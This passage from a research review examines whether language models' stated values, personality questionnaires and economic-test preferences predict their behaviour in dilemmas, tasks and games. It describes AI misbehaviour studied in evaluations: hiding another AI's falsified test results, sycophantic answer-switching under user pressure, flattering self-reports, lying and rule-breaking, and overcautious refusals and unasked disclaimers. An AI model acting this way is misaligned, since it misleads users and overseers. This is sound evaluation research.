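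Individual people differed much more, but some of that is noise, since they gave the same answer only 69% of the time when they saw the same scenario twice. The models' questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% between wordings of the prompt, while their scenario choices varied by only 2.5%.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told four models which value to follow, and the models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time. When the researchers instead told them to play a person who strongly holds the value, accuracy fell, but by no more than 6.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call this drop "role-play resistance", but the high accuracy may be the more important result. The models could usually tell which action a value recommends, so a failure to understand the values can't explain much of the gap.

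### Small changes in context

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether models follow the general principles they favor when they make concrete choices. They wrote 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and gave each one several concrete versions that differed in a single detail. They estimated how often a model favored a principle in ten paraphrases of the general question and how often its concrete choices followed that principle. The two rates differed on average by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

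They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and conclude from it that context affects GPT-4.1 more deeply (0.697 against 0.424). This conclusion is less reliable, because for one of the questions about risk they report a 31-point shift in Gemini's share but a divergence of zero. These figures can't both be right, since the divergence is zero only if nothing has shifted.

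The study's best examples change a detail that shouldn't matter. GPT-4.1 had agreed that people should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who contributed 5% less than others insisted on equal bonuses, the model attributed this to self-interest. When the model itself had contributed less, it chose the more flattering explanation, that performance is hard to measure. In a dating scenario, the model chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the richer one when it played Kate. Its explanations referred to compatibility and never mentioned gender.

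Other comparisons are weaker because an answer to the general question doesn't imply a particular answer to the concrete one. The general question about dating is about what *people* prioritize, which is a matter of fact. GPT-4.1 also answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but later chose not to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation because they assume the first answer expressed a utilitarian principle, but someone could consistently accept the first trade and reject the second. To test whether models avoid gender stereotypes, Gu and colleagues had them fill in a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer and allowed only "she" or "he", so the models couldn't give a neutral answer.

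Wang and colleagues object that the concrete cases are also hypothetical. Their objection applies equally to the Reddit scenarios and to the dilemmas that have become the most common test of this kind.

### Ranking values by their wins in dilemmas

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of scenarios, AIRiskDilemmas, around choices that a future AI system might face, to get an early warning of dangerous behavior. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results. Exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model under test must decide whether to hide the deception in its report.

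Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labeled the values behind each action, using a list of 16 that Chiu and colleagues drew from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the tested model chooses to report a deception, for example, truthfulness beats protection. The researchers used each value's wins and losses across 3,000 dilemmas to compute its Elo score, then ranked the values by score. For the stated ranking, they asked the model directly which of two values matters more, using every pair in both orders and five wordings, or 1,200 questions in all.

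The models' stated rankings of values were no help in predicting the rankings from their choices in the dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at ρ = −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy ranked 14th in both models' stated values and first in their choices. With only 16 values, chance could plausibly produce any ρ between about −0.5 and 0.5, so these negative correlations don't show that the models' choices oppose their stated values.

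Noise in the dilemmas can't easily explain this, since the scenario rankings were more consistent than the stated ones. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.692 in the dilemmas and 0.629 on the direct questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 and 0.550. The two scores measure slightly different things, though, because the first reflects agreement across five areas of life, such as healthcare and education, and the second across five wordings of a question. Chiu and colleagues conclude that scenario choices are the more reliable way to measure a model's values.

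A ranking of values based on a model's choices can be consistent and still measure those values poorly. Most actions in the dilemmas are labeled with several values, and choosing an action counts in favor of all of them. Suppose a model always picks the more cautious action. If cautious actions are usually labeled with privacy, among other values, privacy will rank at the top even if the model pays no particular attention to it. The direct question is about privacy alone. The two rankings might therefore differ because they measure different things, not because the model fails to act on its stated values.

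Chiu and colleagues also report that the scenario rankings predict risky behavior, which they test in two ways. The first test uses the dilemmas themselves. Actions labeled with truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, and those labeled with creativity were 2.89 times as likely. Because the value and the risk come from the same action, this result describes how the dilemmas pair values with risks and doesn't test whether the rankings predict new behavior.

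The second test uses HarmBench, which measures how well models resist attempts to get harmful help from them, for instance with cybercrime or biological weapons. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (ρ = 0.51), as did those that favored truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40). Models that favored sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) or care (−0.48) tended to be less safe. Six of the 16 values passed the usual significance test, compared with about one expected by chance if none were related to safety. This is decent evidence of a link, although the 28 models include several closely related ones and a rise in one value's score pushes others down.

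However, this correlation comes from comparing different models. A company that trains its models heavily to refuse dangerous requests may also make them choose cautiously in dilemmas, which would produce the correlation even if neither behavior caused the other.

### Leaving out the weak preferences

*Mind the Gap*, the study of 24 models that often gave neutral answers, tested how much of the mismatch in AIRiskDilemmas comes from forcing models to choose. It compared stated and scenario rankings under three sets of rules. When models had to choose in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, as in the original study, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, and the study excluded those answers, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could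 also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

A jump from 0.2 to 0.7 can happen without the model changing or becoming more consistent. Suppose a model's choices in dilemmas rank four values in the order privacy, justice, learning, creativity. When asked directly, it has only two firm preferences, for privacy over learning and for justice over creativity. It has no firm preference in the other four pairs, and if forced to choose, it names whichever value comes first in the alphabet.

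| Value | Rank in dilemmas | Wins with all six pairs | Wins with the two firm pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Justice | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Learning | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

When the model must choose, its stated order is justice, creativity, privacy, learning. Privacy and creativity are each two places from their rank in the dilemmas, and justice and learning are each one place away. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0. If the model can answer "depends" to the four toss-ups, privacy and justice tie for first, learning and creativity tie for last, and ρ rises to 0.89.

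Both numbers are correct. The first fairly summarizes how well the forced answers predict choices in the dilemmas, and the second shows that the model's firm preferences carry over. But the second is based on two of the six pairs, and it can't be used to predict whether the model would put privacy before justice. Part of the real increase might also come from the wording. The new questions ask which value should win when two conflict, and that is closer to a dilemma than asking which is more important.

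Dropping neutral answers is harder to defend in the dilemmas, because there the answer is supposed to represent behavior, and declining to take either action is a behavior. For example, an AI system that finds falsified trial results could refer the matter to a person, and an evaluator would want to know that. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all dilemmas, so any ranking of their values has to be based on the few in which they chose an action. The low correlations found when neutral answers are dropped are therefore weak evidence about whether those models follow their values.

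The relation between a model's ability and its consistency also depends on the rules. Among 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, consistency rose with ability (ρ = 0.58) when the researchers allowed neutral answers only to the direct questions. Consistency had no clear relation to ability under the other two rules (ρ = −0.2 and −0.04).

The researchers then tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. They instructed the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose accordingly. This rarely helped. A few small models improved modestly, but many models got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. However, Liu and colleagues, who used a similar method to study value conflicts, found that a detailed value ranking in the system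 prompt improved agreement with a target ranking by 14%. According to *Mind the Gap*, that gain was about 23% with three values but only 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be too long to help.

The scoring might also be at fault. To follow the instruction, a model has to work out which values support each action, and its answer may differ from the labels that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned. A model could then follow its ranking and still appear to ignore it. This explanation is more plausible because accuracy was high in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, where the model had one value to follow and each action had one label. Asking the models to name the values behind each action before choosing would show how often they disagree with the labels.

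### Is the answer about the model at all?

Even when a model's statement predicts its choice, the statement may not reflect anything particular to that model. Most assistants protect private data, so a model that says it would protect private data will usually be right, but so would anyone who predicted this of assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine existing evaluations, which cover behavior such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working with tools. They split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model misbehaved in each. In the flattery test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the model misbehaves if it drops a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

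When the 12 models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.04 on average. Presenting the decision as a conflict between the model's stated values raised this only to 0.09. One problem was that Llama 3.3 70B predicted it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, and predictions that never vary can't correlate with behavior. Asking which of two situations would bring out more of the behavior gave a higher correlation (0.22), perhaps because the model didn't have to say how often it would show the behavior.

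When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. It was 0.28 when they showed the models the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when they used the average of what *other* models predicted about themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. For harmful behavior, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

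The earlier studies did not test whether one model's stated values predict another model's choices, a control that would be easy to add. If GPT-4o's stated values predict Claude's scenario choices as well as Claude's own do, the correlation shows that both models have learned what assistants usually do. This is likely in the Reddit scenarios, because the models' choices there were nearly identical.

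The problem seems to persist in newer models. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models. Similar behavior across models doesn't always explain the inaccuracy. On two evaluations in which models work as agents under a set of rules, most of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model, yet plain self-reports correlated with behavior at only 0.01 and 0.08.

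## Do questionnaires about character predict conduct?

Character includes more than values. Psychologists usually describe it through traits that should show in many situations, most often the "Big Five" of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In a typical questionnaire, people rate how well short descriptions fit them, such as "is talkative" or "worries a lot". Researchers often give these questionnaires to language models too, partly because a few dozen questions would be a very easy way to forecast behavior.

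### Coherent profiles that don't predict

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that models answer such questionnaires much as a person with a settled character would. They compared six base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. Their traits also correlated roughly as they do in people. For example, self-regulation (controlling oneself and sticking to goals) rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism.

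Han and colleagues then tested the behavior of 12 assistant models. The models played a card game about risk, sorted words in a test for stereotypes, stated their confidence in answers to factual questions, and answered moral dilemmas before and after hearing that the user disagreed. Han and colleagues used research on people to predict which traits should go with which behavior, such as agreeableness with giving in to the user. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, where chance would give 50%. Counting all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the predicted direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%.

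Matching the human direction is a strange standard for prediction, though. If a model gave in less whenever it rated itself more agreeable, its behavior would be predictable, but the study would count this as a mismatch. And 24% of the links were significant, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. The results show that nobody should interpret a model's trait scores as a psychologist would interpret a person's, but they are weaker evidence that the scores contain no information.

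In a further experiment, telling models to be agreeable changed how they described themselves but had little effect on how much they gave in to the user. The researchers gave this instruction using three kinds of prompt, then tested whether they could tell from a model's answers or behavior that it had received it. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by about 50. The same increase in giving in to the user multiplied those odds by about 1.03, and by no more than 1.4 with any of the prompts.

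Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral outlook that psychologists had developed for people. They also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Scores on the tests were related to each other as they are in people, so models with higher racism scores also tended to have higher sexism scores (ρ = 0.47). But the correlations between test scores and behavior were weakly positive or negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt women when they apply for jobs.

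Larger models tended to score lower on racism than smaller ones from the same family, yet their housing recommendations favored white users more. These correlations compare different models, so something that changes with size could affect both the scores and the recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire mainly measures how a model reacts to being asked about prejudice.

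### Why the profiles look coherent

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize what a question is about and answer accordingly. They gave eight open-weight models two questionnaires on Schwartz's values and two on the Big Five. To measure behavior, they used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prewritten replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. They calculated the probability that each model would produce each reply word for word. A model whose strongest value is benevolence should, on average, assign higher probabilities to benevolent replies.

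Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Correlations between the questionnaires and the probabilities a model assigned to prewritten replies were lower, averaging about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for traits. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they found close to their own thinking, so the lower correlations can't be because the replies are unrelated to what the questionnaires measure. The gap also remained after the researchers corrected for length, which makes a reply less probable whatever its content. A more important limitation is that the models didn't write these replies, so the probabilities may not show what the models would write in a free conversation.

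The models could easily tell what a questionnaire item was meant to measure. When Song and colleagues asked them to identify the value or trait behind each item, the models' F1 scores were 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires, but only 0.09 on the requests and replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the subject less obvious. For instance, a model rated whether it keeps talking when others have nothing left to say, instead of whether it "is talkative". In the original Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers. After the rewrite it explained 24%, compared with 9% expected by chance. The share fell less for the values questionnaire, from 53% to 43%, with 23% expected by chance.

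So the answers are coherent partly because models recognize that several items concern the same trait and answer them alike. This may help explain why Han and colleagues found more coherent profiles in assistants than in base models. In four pairs of base and assistant models, assistant training made answers to the original values questionnaire more consistent but made no difference with the disguised items. Answers to the disguised items also agreed somewhat better with the reply probabilities, so better-written questionnaires might predict conduct better.

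### Asking about the task itself

Because broad traits predict specific behavior poorly even in people, Kocielnik and colleagues, who include most of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, compared the Big Five with questions about the very task the model was about to do. They tested 11 models on four tasks:

- In the card game, the model decides in each of 20 rounds how many of 32 cards to flip. Flipping more cards can earn more points, but a losing card wipes out the gains for that round.
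- In the sycophancy task, the model answers 52 moral dilemmas twice, and the second time the user suggests the opposite answer. The outcome is how often the model switches.
- In the honesty task, the model answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating.
- In the implicit bias task, the model sorts words such as "peace" and "hostile" under group labels such as "Black" and "White". It does this for six kinds of stereotype.

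Each task had two strategies, usually opposites. Before the card game, the model might rate how firmly it intended to follow "a loss-averse strategy", and in another run "a gain-seeking strategy". Other items asked whether the strategy was a good idea, whether the model felt expected to follow it and whether it would be able to. The researchers never told the model to be consistent, and they then scored how closely its behavior fitted the strategy named in the questionnaire.

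When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, these specific questions predicted the models' behavior about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. The correlation averaged 0.40 over the card game, sycophancy and honesty, which the researchers group together because they involve deliberate choices. Over all four tasks, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the strongest correlation (0.75), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.53. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even though those items were also in the same conversation as the task. Their best correlations on the three tasks were 0.06 or 0.07, and only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance.

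The specific questions had an advantage in this comparison besides their precision, because they name a strategy that the model can then follow and the Big Five items don't. The Big Five also had little chance of predicting anything in this design, because the researchers varied only technical settings, such as the temperature and a one-line instruction. When they repeated the Big Five under the same settings in another conversation, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait, so the small changes in a model's trait scores were almost entirely noise. We can't tell from this result whether a large, lasting difference in agreeableness would affect behavior.

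### Removing the questionnaire from the conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. They kept the technical settings the same but mentioned no strategy during the task. The first two columns of numbers below show how well self-reports predicted behavior in each arrangement. The last two show whether a model's self-reports and its behavior were each similar in both arrangements.

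| Task | Prediction, same session | Prediction, separate sessions | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar, so the change must have come mainly from their behavior. The models never switched to the user's view after answering questions about independent judgment, but they switched 43% of the time after questions about deferring to the user and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from standing firm to usually giving in. A company that asked its model about independence and then tested it in the same conversation would wrongly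 conclude that the model resists pressure from users.

For the card game, both links are weak, and the drop from 0.22 to 0.12 is too small to distinguish from chance. Averaged over all four tasks, the link stayed clearly positive across sessions for only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.75 to 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38 to 0.66). The link dropped the most, from 0.72 to −0.14, for Qwen3 235B, the one model that had beaten chance in *The Personality Illusion*.

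### Context priming or a common cause

A model's self-reports may be linked to its behavior because the answers it has given remain in the context and influence what it does next (context priming), or because training shaped both how it describes itself and how it acts. Only the second kind of link would persist in a new conversation.

Besides separating the sessions, Kocielnik and colleagues compare how much self-reports and behavior change when the questionnaire switches from one strategy to the other. They measure both changes in standard deviations and divide the change in self-reports by the change in behavior. They take a ratio below 1 as a sign of priming, and one above 1 as a sign that the behavior is anchored in training. For sycophancy, self-reports changed by 0.92 and behavior by 7.50, a ratio of 0.12. The ratio was 0.56 for the card game, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit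 bias.

The evidence for priming is strong. In the card game, models flipped 18.9 cards on average after questions about seeking gains and 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses. With no questionnaire they flipped 8.9, so cautious play seems to be their default. The Big Five questionnaire mentions neither cards nor users, yet models that had just completed it flipped 13.2 cards and switched to the user's view 17% of the time, instead of 55%. Asking a model about itself can apparently change the behavior the questions are supposed to predict.

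The case for a common cause is less convincing. For honesty, most of the surviving link comes from three models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlations across sessions were between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the others were at 0.15 or below. The researchers attribute the link to lasting differences between models, so that a model with a better attitude to calibrated confidence also handles confidence better. But their regression found a clear effect within models (0.44) and almost none between them (−0.07). They also call the honesty result provisional, because the two honesty strategies aren't opposites and so one of their checks can't be used.

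For implicit bias, the correlation is negative, so models seem to do the opposite of what they intend. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try so hard to suppress a stereotype that it becomes stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models sort words in the same stereotyped way whatever they are asked. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 7 and its intention to sort quickly and intuitively at 3, then produces the same stereotyped lists both times. The lists fit the first strategy badly and the second well, so the stronger intention goes with the worse fit. This gives a strongly negative correlation even though the behavior never changed. The explanation matches the near-perfect consistency of 0.98 in the table. The finding would still be important, because an auditor could not take reassurance from a model's stated intention to avoid bias.

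The same design limits what the honesty and sycophancy results show. In the plots, the points form two clusters, one for each strategy, so the correlations mostly show that models act more in line with the strategy they endorse more strongly. They don't show that a model follows through more when it rates its intention at 6 than when it rates it at 5. Only the card game also shows the link within each strategy, and its correlation is the weakest of the four.

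### Personas

There is no reason to expect a model's character to change with the temperature or the random seed, so Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. If the link had disappeared only because the models had no stable identity across conversations, the personas should have restored it.

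The personas made self-reports more consistent between sessions. Consistency rose from 0.01 to 0.61 for self-rated openness and from 0.53 to 0.67 for intentions. But no model gained a link between self-reports and behavior. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, the correlation between them rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. The correlations for the card game and implicit bias hardly changed. In the two models that already had a positive link, it weakened but stayed positive.

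This is also a fairer test of the Big Five, at least for openness, because the scores now varied in a repeatable way. Within a single conversation, openness correlated at 0.21 with risk-taking in the card game, roughly what psychologists would expect in people, and at −0.08 with honesty. In separate sessions, none of the reported trait correlations exceeded 0.07. The low correlations may be partly due to the personas, because being a discus thrower implies little about how many cards someone would flip. The agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion* was much more relevant to the behavior being tested, but it also had little effect.

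Song and colleagues found a similar split with personas defined by age, sex, politics and education. They compared how each persona changed a model's values with how the corresponding group's values differ in a large European survey. On the longer values questionnaire, the average similarity between the model's changes and the human differences was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the reply probabilities, it was −0.03. Researchers who use personas to simulate survey respondents could therefore get realistic questionnaire answers from a model that doesn't otherwise respond like the people it is imitating.

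### A questionnaire written for language models

These trait and attitude tests describe people, and models might differ in ways that human vocabulary misses. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about known assistant behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers and looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together. He named the five resulting factors responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They were highly reliable and didn't match the Big Five.

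To measure behavior, he sent each model 20 ordinary requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A panel of three language models rated every reply on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. If the new questionnaire worked, models that described themselves as guarded should have written replies that readers found guarded.

The models' self-reports mostly didn't predict how people rated their replies. The correlation between the two averaged 0.09 over the five factors, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human and model raters agreed with each other much better (0.51), so the replies did contain differences that raters could see. The failure is clearest for guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings but a correlation of −0.14 between those ratings and self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated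 it almost two standard deviations above average.

Verbosity was the one partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but this is uncertain because with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a reply. The items are mainly about disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and of the features that could be counted, self-reported verbosity was most clearly linked to those offers (0.35).

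Contreras also found that relying on language models as judges could mislead researchers about responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user, organizes its answer and engages with the request. Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from model judges but only at 0.18 with ratings from people. Without human raters, researchers would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked well. The judges may share the tested models' picture of a good assistant, and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the effect. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04) and comes from a single test on 25 models, so it needs repeating. Still, model judges are common in this field. Jung and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to score moral advice.

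The new questionnaire makes it unlikely that self-reports fail only because they borrow human vocabulary. Its items came from the behavior of language models, yet most of its factors predicted that behavior no better than human inventories do. The rating scale could still be the cause. Sixty of the 300 items instead described a scenario and offered four possible responses. Their ranking of the models was unrelated to the ranking from rating-scale items on the same subjects (a correlation of −0.07), so the models' self-descriptions depended on the question format. The study compared models with each other, so it doesn't show how well self-reports predict behavior within a single model.

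Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, provide good evidence that questionnaires don't fail because models behave too erratically to predict. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behavior, such as taking financial risks or giving in to others, each with two equally sensible options. When they split the scenarios of one kind in half, the two halves gave nearly the same profile of a model (average correlation 0.93). But the model's questionnaire scores on the same patterns differed from its choices in the scenarios by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Models often described themselves as more prone to rash decisions when upset than their choices suggested, so the errors weren't always flattering.

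However, the profiles changed with the model's role. A model's profiles were similar between advice on everyday life and advice on practical tasks (0.89), but less similar between what it said it would do itself and how it carried out a task (0.63). A model answers questionnaires about itself, so even an accurate questionnaire might describe its first-person choices better than how it carries out tasks.

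## Do preferences from economic tests carry over to games and risky decisions?

Economists usually measure generosity by having people divide money with a stranger rather than describe themselves. They measure attitudes to risk by offering a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. Researchers trust many of these tests in people because the scores are reliable and predict choices about real money. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts examined whether such tests also predict how language models play games that can require trade-offs between their own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment.

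### Fifteen tests and three games

The study used three open models: Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. Each model took fifteen economic tests, ten established and five new, with 220 choices in total. In some tests, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chooses between tokens for itself and either a payment to an environmental non-profit or the retirement of EU emission permits. These are all one-off decisions that nobody responds to.

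The models then played three games against a scripted partner, for one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and decided how many to commit. The model knew the partner's rule, such as committing 5 every time or copying the model's previous move.

- In the public goods game, each contributed token returns less than a token to the giver but also pays the partner, and the two payments add up to more than a token. Contributions help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others.
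- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. The environment also suffers.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players put effort into harvesting a shared stock. Too much effort lowers the return for both and can make the stock collapse.

Each game had 500 scenarios. Every model played 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once. The models played the games and took the tests in separate conversations.

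### Separating values from mistakes

If a model contributes little, it may not care about its partner. It may also have overlooked that the partner will copy it in the next round. Abels and colleagues try to separate these explanations with what they call the Preference-Behavior Model, which has one part for what a model values and another for how it chooses. The first part is a utility function:

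U = (m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE) / 10

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings, and E is the environmental outcome. The weight on money is m, and the altruism parameter a is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. The model values only its own earnings when a is 0, and values both players' earnings equally when a is 0.5. A positive q penalizes a gap between the players' earnings, and a negative q rewards one. The weight on the environment is e. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1, so they measure only relative importance.

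The function needs all four terms because the same choice can have several motives. A model might share tokens out of altruism or because it dislikes inequality. The scenarios therefore put motives in conflict. For example, when contributions harm the environment, a model that cares about its partner should give tokens, while one that cares about the environment should keep them.

The second part gives each possible action a value Q, the utility it adds now plus what the model can gain in later rounds. It then converts these values into probabilities:

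P(action) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

P_full and P_one are both proportional to exp(βQ + bR). P_full uses values that take the later rounds into account, and P_one uses values for the current round only. R is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise. The last term divides by 11 because a player can commit any whole number from 0 to 10. The rule describes five ways in which a model can fall short of playing perfectly:

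- Precision (β) is how reliably the model picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random. The rule needs this term because models sometimes take the second-best action, and cheap mistakes are more common than expensive ones.
- Discounting (δ, which enters through Q) reduces the value of later rounds. Without it, a model that neglects the future benefits of cooperation would look selfish.
- Short planning (ω) is the share of decisions in which the model considers only the current round. A fixed discount can't describe a model that plans ahead on some moves and ignores the future on others.
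- Repetition (b) is a pull towards or away from the previous action. A model that contributes 5 tokens five times in a row may have made one decision and stuck to it.
- Lapses (ε) are random choices unrelated to value. Precision alone makes a terrible move almost impossible, so without this term a few terrible moves would make the model look imprecise everywhere.

Leaving out these mechanisms and assuming near-perfect play generally made predictions of held-out choices worse. Even with the mechanisms, values and mistakes aren't perfectly separated, since Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different mixtures of the two can explain the same choices. For the fifteen tests, which have no later rounds, they use only precision and lapses.

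### Generous in tests, self-interested in games

When the models received no instructions about what to value, the tests implied that all three cared about the other person's earnings roughly as much as their own, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game.

The environment usually mattered less in the games too. Its weight was near zero for all three models in the common-pool game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where Gemma's weight was somewhat larger. All three models gave the environment more weight in the collective-risk dilemma, though still less than in the tests. Inequality hardly mattered in either setting.

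A simple example shows how much the difference in altruism matters. Imagine that contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens and gives the partner 0.8. If inequality and the environment play no role, the contribution changes the weighted earnings by

−0.6(1 − a) + 0.8a

The net value of giving a token is +0.1 for a model with an altruism of 0.5, which should give it, and −0.53 for a model with an altruism of 0.05, which should keep it. At a precision of 20, the first model would be about seven times as likely to give all ten tokens as to give none, and the second would be about 40,000 times as likely to give none. Givers lost less per token in the actual study than in this example. When both players earned at the same rate, the giver lost at most 0.475 per token and the partner gained at least 0.525, so a model that valued both players equally should always have given unless the environment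 or inequality weighed against it.

But different weights don't always lead to different behavior. In the collective-risk dilemma, when players have a 90% chance of losing everything they kept, even a selfish player gains by contributing anything less than 9 tokens to prevent the loss. In the common-pool game, restraint can raise a player's own return while protecting the partner and the stock. Abels and colleagues therefore also compared outcomes, using the weights from the tests to predict the final round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the partner ended up with little although the tests implied a balanced split.

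Poor planning can't fully explain this gap, because the final round leaves nothing to plan for. But a model that tends to repeat its earlier choices could carry an early planning mistake into that round. The one-round games avoid this problem, so analyzing them separately would be a cleaner test.

The tests and the games also differ in ways that have little to do with strategy. The recipient in the tests gets only what the model allocates, while the partner in the games has tokens of its own. The environmental tests involve a non-profit and real emission permits, while the games use abstract environmental units. A model could sensibly care more about the permits. The results show that the standard tests are a poor guide to how these models play, but they don't show that competition between goals makes the models more selfish. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing goals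 while presenting the outcomes in the same way, which would help to settle whether it does.

### Predicting one game from another

How a model played one game was a better guide to how it played another. Most of the evidence comes from models that had been told what to value. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment and one that cares equally about its own and other people's money. Every persona had a set of intended weights, except one that cares about nothing.

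For each persona, they took the weights and decision habits fitted in one game and used them to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a near-perfect player that knew the persona's intended weights. The fitted model usually predicted the actual choice at least as often as the near-perfect player did. It did slightly worse at predicting the common-pool game for Qwen, and at predicting the public goods game from the common-pool game for Muse. For all three models and on all six measures of accuracy, fits from the collective-risk dilemma predicted each of the other two games better than fits from the remaining game did. This may be because the collective-risk dilemma shares a personal cost of contributing with the public goods game and a threshold for collective harm with the common-pool game.

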